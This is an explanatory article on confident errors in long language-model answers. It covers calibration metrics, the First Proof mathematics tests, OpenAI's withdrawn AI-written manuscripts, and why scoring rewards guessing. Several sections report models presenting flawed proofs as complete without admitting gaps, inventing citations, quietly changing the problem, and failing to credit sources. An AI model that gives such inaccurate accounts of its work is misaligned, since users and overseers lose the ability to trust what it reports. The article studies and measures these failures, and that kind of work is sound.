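# Confident errors in long answers from large language models: causes, calibration and detection

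## What is a confident error, and how is confidence scored?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers can fill several pages with calculations, citations and arguments, and some are wrong. A confident error is a wrong claim, step or final answer that a model gives without any sign of doubt, or with a high stated probability of being right. For example, a model that writes "I think it was 1912, but I am not sure" when the year was 1913 has made an error, but not a confident one.

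In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. They ran the test in May 2025 and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but each had exactly the same form as a correct answer.

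### How a model writes an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

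$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Each further token multiplies this by at most 1, so a long answer has a tiny probability however good it is. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. In this example, the result is 0.71.

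Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early error stays in the input for the rest of the answer. The probabilities also measure how likely the tokens are, not whether the answer is true, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* when discussing their use as a measure of confidence. For example, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer but have different probabilities, and neither probability is the chance that the answer is correct.

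The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of data, and a language model learns to predict the next word. The text carries no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. The product of this stage is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it worked examples, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. (Most of the tests by which developers judge the result give a guess a better expected score than an "I don't know".)

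Many recent models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle, adapted from real responses, about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning made a confident error, answering "sugar cube" and giving a line-by-line justification that included why a white cube counts as dark. The reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean. However, its chain of thought included a claim that the pencil and the candle fit well, supported by a reason that counts against them.

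### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Typical examples are an invented court case and a wrong birthday. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from what comes before it, even if every fact in it is true. For example, "The drug lowers blood pressure; the patient's blood pressure fell; so the patient took the drug" may contain no false facts. A reader can check a birthday or a court case by looking it up, but can find a bad inference only by following the argument.

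Some errors fit more than one category. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. They class this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that contradicts the prompt. It could just as well be classed as a failure to carry out a simple procedure, since the model needed no outside fact.

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts logical fallacies as a kind of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their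 own work had done so. Kim and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness, which is the same as a confident error, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty.

"Confabulation", which some authors prefer, is used even less consistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, uses it for a wrong answer that is also arbitrary and changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the same word for an error that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects; if some variation does recover the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The wrong answer about sotorasib is therefore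 a confabulation under the first definition but a semantic illusion under the second. A result about "hallucination" or "confabulation" in one paper may not apply to another that defines the word differently.

### One wrong step in a long answer

Suppose a user asks what a workshop for 40 people will cost, with three meals per person at 12 euros a meal, 600 euros for the room, and a 10% service charge on everything. The model replies in five steps.

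| Step | What the model writes | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × 3 = 120 meals | 120 |
| 2 | 120 × 12 = 1,240 euros for food | 1,440 |
| 3 | 1,240 + 600 = 1,840 euros with the room | 2,040 |
| 4 | 10% of 1,840 = 184 euros service charge | 204 |
| 5 | 1,840 + 184 = 2,024 euros in total | 2,244 |

Only step 2 contains a mistake. The arithmetic in steps 3, 4 and 5 is correct, but it uses the wrong number from step 2, so the total is 220 euros too low. The text reads well throughout. The user supplied the headcount, the prices and the percentage, so this is a reasoning error, and searching the web would not reveal it.

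Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call the mistake in step 2 a native error. They call a later step an accumulation error if it is valid on its own but relies on a wrong earlier step. To tell the two apart, they identify each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The premises of step 5 are steps 3 and 4. A checker who reads only those three steps will find nothing wrong, and has to trace the premises back to step 2 to see why the total is off.

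Other groups label the same situation differently. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as incorrect if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and it is given the same error type as the original. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) cuts each chain off after its first wrong step, so later steps are not counted. For the catering estimate, the first convention gives four wrong steps out of five, and the second gives one out of two. Published error rates per step depend heavily on which convention is used.

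A single verdict of right or wrong describes a one-line answer well, but a long answer may make dozens of claims. The claims in a biography are mostly independent, so a wrong birth year doesn't make the list of books wrong. In a derivation or a plan, a mistake may invalidate everything that depends on it, and the original mistake can be hard to find. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a visual tool for diagnosing such failures, describes a 97-step reasoning trace with a wrong result. A participant traced the dependencies back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had written that it must borrow one from the thousands but had not reduced the digit.

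An answer marked "right" can also follow from faulty reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but reached a correct final answer, so the answer alone did not reveal the error. In 22 of them the error did not undermine the answer: eight had an error that lay in an exploratory branch or that the model repaired before concluding, seven had an error in a side claim, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. In the other two, the argument for the answer failed and the model reached the right answer by luck. The sample is small, and raters disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

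### Scoring confidence

Since models will sometimes give wrong answers, it helps to have a warning when an answer may be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three possible sources: the token probabilities, a confidence that the model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can conflict, and most users see only the text. Confidence also depends on when it is measured. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence before the chain of thought concerns the question, while confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6 on every attempt. Afterwards, it is close to 1 for the six correct answers and close to 0 for the four wrong ones.

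Scoring requires two inputs per answer: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $q$,

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

so that of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the accuracy, when the difference is positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

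Take 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 70 are right. Overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. (For comparison, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found an average of 88% confidence against 79% accuracy across 11 models.)

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

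$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.20. The two measures differ when errors in opposite directions cancel. If a model gives 90% confidence for half its answers and 50% for the other half, and 70% of each half are right, its overconfidence is zero but its ECE is 0.20. Michael and colleagues report both measures because ECE does not show the direction of the error.

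The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, each right answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81. The average, called the Brier score, is (0.7 + 24.3)/100 = 0.25, the same as if the model had given 50% confidence to every answer.

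AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. If 70 answers are right, 30 are wrong, and all have 90% confidence, then all 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

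Other ways of stating confidence in the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, give quite different profiles.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong | 0.26 | 0.26 or 0.28 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 90% on 60 right and 10 wrong, 60% on 10 right and 20 wrong | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.175 | 0.76 |

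The model that assigns 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 30 wrong answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes this as a key limitation of ECE. The model that assigns 99% or 90% has the opposite fault. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but all the answers it rates at 90% are wrong. Its ECE is 0.26 if both confidence levels share a bin and 0.28 if each has its own, a small example of the sensitivity to binning that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about.

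The Brier score responds to both faults. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability: if the chance of being right is 0.7, the expected cost 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² is lowest at p = 0.7. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let group $k$ have share $w_k$, confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, with overall accuracy $a$. Then

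$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (p_k - a_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The last term is 0.21 in every row of the table because each row has 70 right answers. Giving every answer 90% confidence adds a calibration penalty of 0.04. Giving every answer 70% removes that penalty but gets no credit for resolution, the second term, which rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. The perfect ranking gets the full 0.21 credit for resolution but has a calibration penalty of 0.243.

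Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it ignores the absolute values of the confidence scores; adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. That seems right for a person who reads a single answer. But a developer with a record of past answers could set a threshold at 95% and discard all 30 errors of the model that ranks perfectly. The developer can often repair poor calibration too, by mapping each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. For a model that gives 90% confidence every time, this mapping would turn each 90% into 70%, which repairs the calibration but leaves AUROC at 0.5, so the wrong answers are as hard to find as before.

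All of these formulas need a right-or-wrong label for each confidence, and long answers don't come with such labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an unsolved problem how to choose the confidence and the label for open-ended text, and note that scoring only the final answer misses mistakes in the reasoning. Asking the model for a confidence on each step would cover the reasoning, but we would still have to decide how to label steps that inherit an error. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of the five steps in the catering estimate, its overconfidence is 0.10 when only step 2 counts as wrong, and 0.70 when steps 3, 4 and 5 count as wrong too.

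## What do wrong long answers look like?

Mathematical proofs are useful for studying confident errors because every step has to hold, so an expert who reads the whole proof can usually say where it fails and why. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not yet published, and experts then read the answers in full.

### The first batch of First Proof

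*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published its first batch of ten questions in February 2026, from fields as far apart as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. Each had come up in the research of one of the organisers, who had already proved the answer in about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, small results on the way to a larger one. The organisers kept their solutions encrypted until 13 February, so a model could search the web for methods but would not find a solution to copy.

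On 4 and 5 February they gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using two prompts, one that allowed web search and one that discouraged it. Both prompts said that the question had an answer and required a rigorous and complete one that met the standards of the mathematical literature. Neither said that the model could report being stuck.

Only Questions 9 and 10 received an essentially correct answer. Tammy Kolda, who set Question 10, judged the model's solution better than her own because it needs less computation. But she then found its main idea in an existing paper that the model had not cited. On Question 9, some other runs wrongly claimed that the relations the question asks for do not exist.

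That count of two covers only the organisers' own tests of public models. Anyone else could spend a week on the questions, using any system. OpenAI tried them with unreleased models and feedback from human experts, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of its ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. First Proof did not grade outside attempts, so any larger count for this batch rests on informal judgement and includes attempts made with unreleased models or human help.

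Howlett also writes that the AI systems could produce confident proofs for every problem, but not every answer was confident. On Question 6, which is about graphs, Gemini claimed to have a proof but explained only vaguely how to finish it. ChatGPT said it could not answer the question and offered a correct partial result. On Question 2, the model noted in some attempts but not others that it had solved an easier problem than the one posed.

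### Four patterns in the failed proofs

After the test, each organiser who had set a question wrote a short post-mortem on the best answers to it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures into four patterns: invented citations, unsupported premises, changes to the problem that the answer doesn't mention, and local steps that the proof never shows fit together.

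The clearest invented citations are in answers to Question 5, in algebraic topology. Andrew Blumberg, who wrote the question, found that several runs cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel. One run invented a paper and credited it with the result. A reader can catch such an error by looking up the source, without understanding the proof.

An unsupported premise is harder to catch. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call the pattern "premise smuggling": the model states a substantial claim as if it were background knowledge, with no proof and no citation. Their main example is Question 1, by Martin Hairer, about a probability distribution $\mu$ over random fields that comes from quantum field theory in three dimensions. Suppose we shift every field by the same smooth function $\psi$, which gives a new distribution $T_\psi\mu$. Do the two distributions agree on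 which events have probability zero? The correct answer is no. In some runs, the model started from the claim that $\mu$ agrees in this sense with a simpler distribution $\nu$, the free field. If $\sim$ stands for this agreement, the argument is

$$\mu \sim \nu \sim T_\psi \nu \sim T_\psi \mu$$

The middle link is true, and the other two follow from the premise. The premise holds in two dimensions but is false in three. By the definitions used so far, this is a hallucination rather than a reasoning error, because every step follows from what comes before it.

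Banerjee and Bhattacharjee write that the model introduced this premise as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but that wording comes from their own later run of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hairer's post-mortem describes the false premise but not how the model phrased it.

Models can change a problem without saying so, as they did with Question 3, by Lauren Williams. The question requires a random process whose long-run frequencies match a given formula, and it rules out processes whose own rules use that formula. The models' best answer was the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that builds a process from any target formula and is therefore excluded. Other answers replaced the question's polynomials with a related family for which Williams and two co-authors had already published a solution. The change was subtler in some attempts at Question 2, which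 requires one object that works in every case. Those attempts constructed a different object for each case, which is an easier problem with a well-known solution.

In the fourth pattern, each local step is right but the proof never shows that the steps fit together. Question 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, asks whether a surface made of flat faces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed while keeping a certain geometric property. The two best answers correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then tried to join the pieces. One assumed that the neighbourhoods of the corners and edges do not overlap, although every edge ends at a corner. The other changed the surface near the edges while smoothing the corners, so its method for smoothing the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found it, because the answer did not address whether the choices made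 at different corners and edges were compatible. He found the wrong line in the first answer only after a careful reading. He thinks a mathematician could repair both proofs with long computations.

Some failures don't fit neatly into one pattern. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee count a "standard Howe-vector existence result" in an answer to Question 2 as an invented citation. Paul Nelson, who set the question, objects to it because a condition in the stated result can never hold, which sounds more like a false premise. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also mention a possible fifth pattern, "vague completion", for Gemini's answer to Question 6, but treat it as a weak form of the fourth. In the one serious attempt at the general case of Question 4, ChatGPT similarly spent three pages on standard facts, made one false claim, and then asserted that a known technique would finish the proof.

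The post-mortems also show how experts can reject a proof without first finding the wrong line. Question 4 is about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. Nikhil Srivastava, who wrote the question, noted that ChatGPT's argument never used this condition. The argument could not succeed, because the inequality fails for polynomials in general. Question 7 is whether a manifold with certain properties can exist, and the models' proofs used only two general properties of such a manifold. Shmuel Weinberger pointed to a published construction that has both, so no proof from those two properties alone could work. Most readers of a long answer don't know the subject well enough to have such counterexamples ready.

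### An audit of eight proofs

To see how common the first two patterns are, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash: three for Question 1, two for Question 2 and three for Question 5. All eight were wrong. One reader checked them by hand and found that each argument depended on at least one unsupported premise.

They then tried two automatic checks. The first extracted 22 citations from the proofs and searched for them in an online archive. It matched 16, was inconclusive on six, and confirmed none as invented. The matching was loose. The check counted one citation of a real work on number theory as found because a paper on gravitational waves had an author with a similar name.

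The second check looked for unsupported premises. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "fundamental result", and a language model then judged whether each flagged sentence made a substantial claim without support. The program flagged six sentences. The model crashed on one and judged the other five to be unsupported premises, which the manual reading confirmed. These flags came from four of the eight proofs. The check missed the other four because none of the phrases marked the unsupported premise. One of these proofs applied a real theorem to a formula with an extra twist that the theorem does not cover, although the twist was the point of the question.

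The sample is too small to show much about how well the check works. Even if we treat the cases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 48% to 100% for five correct flags out of five, and 16% to 84% for four proofs caught out of eight. The cases are not really independent, since they come from only three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because the post-mortems had already reported these patterns there. All eight proofs were faulty, so the audit could not measure how often the check would flag a correct proof, and correct proofs contain many legitimate appeals to well-known results.

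Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that letting models look up real papers would not have prevented these failures, which seems right if the models look up only what they cite. But the false premise in Question 1 contradicts a published result, since the physicist James Glimm had observed decades earlier that the two distributions do not agree in three dimensions. A system that looked up every important claim, cited or not, might have found Glimm's observation.

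### The second batch

The second batch, in June 2026, was a more controlled test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and ran every system themselves, with no human help during the run. The problem authors had first tried several public models for up to 30 minutes each, and none had solved any of the ten. The share of wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of how models do on easier mathematics.

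Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem in a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and have models check or improve the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro but also used Gemini and Claude. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also built its harness on GPT-5.5 Pro, and a Princeton team built Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

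The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of random animals, and two or three of 30 expert referees graded each solution. The referees gave most weight to correctness and used four grades. They asked for minor revisions if they were confident that an expert could fix the errors without anyone needing to check the fix. They asked for major revisions if the approach might work but needed significant repair, and rejected the solution if they saw no clear way to save it. A correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations, so the two lowest grades went only to solutions with flawed mathematics.

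| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because technical errors left it without an answer to Problem 6. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed with one of the top two grades, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Press counts of passing solutions vary slightly. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits ProofCouncil with six or seven and ChatGPT with four or five, explaining that some answers lay close to the line between minor and major revisions.

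The referees often complained that a solution treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest step. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 is typical. It is mostly clear and readable, and spends a long time on easy material, but it replaces the crucial step with one vague paragraph that appeals to standard arguments and cites several important works unrelated to the claim. A reader who samples a few paragraphs of such an answer will probably pick sound ones.

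Three of the four patterns from February appear again, though the boundary between an invented citation and an unsupported premise is less clear. Many of the failed solutions cite a real paper that does not contain the result. For Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a "Quoted Theorem" to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the theorem is essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof is trivial. For Problem 3, both ChatGPT and the UCLA harness relied on two lemmas that do not seem to appear in the sources they cited. Referees found an explicit counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas and noted that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would amount to a form of an open conjecture. For Problem 8, the referees thought the claim ProofCouncil took from the literature was probably true, but nobody has published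 a proof of it.

Some answers also changed the problem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in Problem 4, and Momus based its answer to Problem 10 on an invented definition. On Problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Local steps that do not fit together are harder to find in the editors' summaries of the referee reports, perhaps because few of these problems require that kind of construction.

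Three systems with the same main model gave very different answers to Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it cannot, by a different route from the human solution, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The UCLA harness listed conditions that would imply the result but did not show that any of them hold, and it disclosed this gap in its answer. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but at the key point it cited a real result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. The UCLA and ChatGPT answers were both rejected, but only ChatGPT's is a confident error. The organisers remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

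The referees judged that 22 of the 39 solutions needed major revisions or were beyond repair. According to the editors' summaries, four of these contained an open acknowledgement that the full result was not proved (ProofCouncil's on Problem 4, the UCLA harness's on Problem 5, and Momus's on Problems 2 and 5). Two more from Momus were ambiguous. One was described as partial at the start but then read mostly like a complete solution, and the other showed signs that the model had detected its own error. The summaries mention no admission in the remaining 16, though some of these may have contained one, since the editors did not set out to record expressions of doubt. Momus's admissions are also hard to interpret, because its team reported technical faults during the run and disclaimers inserted by the harness. Without Momus, the summaries mention an admission in only two of 13 failed solutions.

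ChatGPT made none of those admissions, although five of its solutions failed. The prompt OpenAI supplied told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged it from reporting a partial one. No run used a different prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the prompt had this effect.

A problem's difficulty for people was a poor predictor of whether the systems would fail. Problem 6's authors had worked seriously on it for four to five months, yet two systems passed it, both with the top grade. Problem 8's authors estimated that an advanced graduate student could solve it, but no system did. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports Williams's suggestion that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. Problem 2 fits this explanation. Three systems solved it by adapting a recent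 paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, and none properly credited him. Two did not cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for another part of the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Experts read every answer in First Proof, but that is difficult when a model produces hundreds of papers at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. About 42% of the main results came with a computer-checked proof.

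Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. In the terms that Mukherjee and colleagues use for steps within one answer, the wrong sign is a native error and the failures in the two dependent manuscripts are accumulation errors, although here the error spread across separate documents.

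OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation.

Sources differ on who found the errors. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A later article, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), cites *Scientific American* as reporting that experts had detected the error before the withdrawal. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports both that researchers identified errors in some of the papers and that OpenAI identified the sign error. Both accounts could be true if outside readers and the company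 noticed it at about the same time. An internal audit that catches such errors within a day would be some reassurance about the remaining papers, unlike a chance discovery by outsiders.

The later Infobae article, dated 29 November 2026, still gives the number of withdrawals as three. It adds, citing *The Conversation*, that other papers needed corrections for faults that had invalidated their conclusions. These corrections sound more serious than most of the changes listed in October.

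Of the 722 manuscripts, 14 were revised and three were withdrawn, or 2.4% in total. This is not an error rate, because experts had read only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, one of which had a computer-checked proof. Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the one on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a computer-checked proof, which make up more than half of the total.

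## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

ChatGPT did not admit a gap in any of its five failed First Proof solutions. Kalai and colleagues offer a general explanation for this in the preprint that contains the birthday example. They argue that pre-training produces plausible falsehoods even if all the training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI.

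### How true training data can lead to false answers

The first half of the argument compares writing with an easier task, classification. A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier has to tell the two apart. Half of its examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier if a text is labeled valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise.

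Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

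The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the examples, but the model writes each accepted error with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Rejected valid texts need a different argument. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. At most $|V|$ of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they can't take up much of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

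Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. With no information about the person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right to reject the wrong dates but wrong to reject the true birthday, which makes up half of the examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. Here $\delta$ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

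A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because the training text rarely abstains. Pre-training works against such a model. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over training texts $x$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the model's probability for the text. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, rescaling them would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$. (Post-training can undo this calibration.)

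Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, disagreeing with researchers who have concluded that it is inevitable in general. A program would never hallucinate if it answered only what it could with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a sample of ten statements about birthdays has five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose subject appears only once, here 20%. Alan Turing used this share to estimate the chance that the next statement is about something not in the sample. A model can only guess or abstain when asked about people absent from its training data, and a calibrated base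 model abstains only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text.

For a training set of $N$ examples with singleton rate $\text{sr}$, Kalai and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. They summarise this as a rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms matter unless the training set is large. With $\delta$ at zero and 364 wrong dates per person, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The rule also explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data.

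The theorem explains invented references less well. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues note that researchers publicise their work, so most papers should appear several times in the training data, on personal pages, CVs and publication servers. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem therefore doesn't account for these hallucinations, which include the nonexistent lemmas and the invented paper in First Proof.

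### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, but this has not happened reliably. One explanation is the way models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and raises it on average whenever $p$ is above zero. If two models know the same facts but only one admits when it is unsure, the one that always guesses scores higher on average.

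Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold $t$, and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

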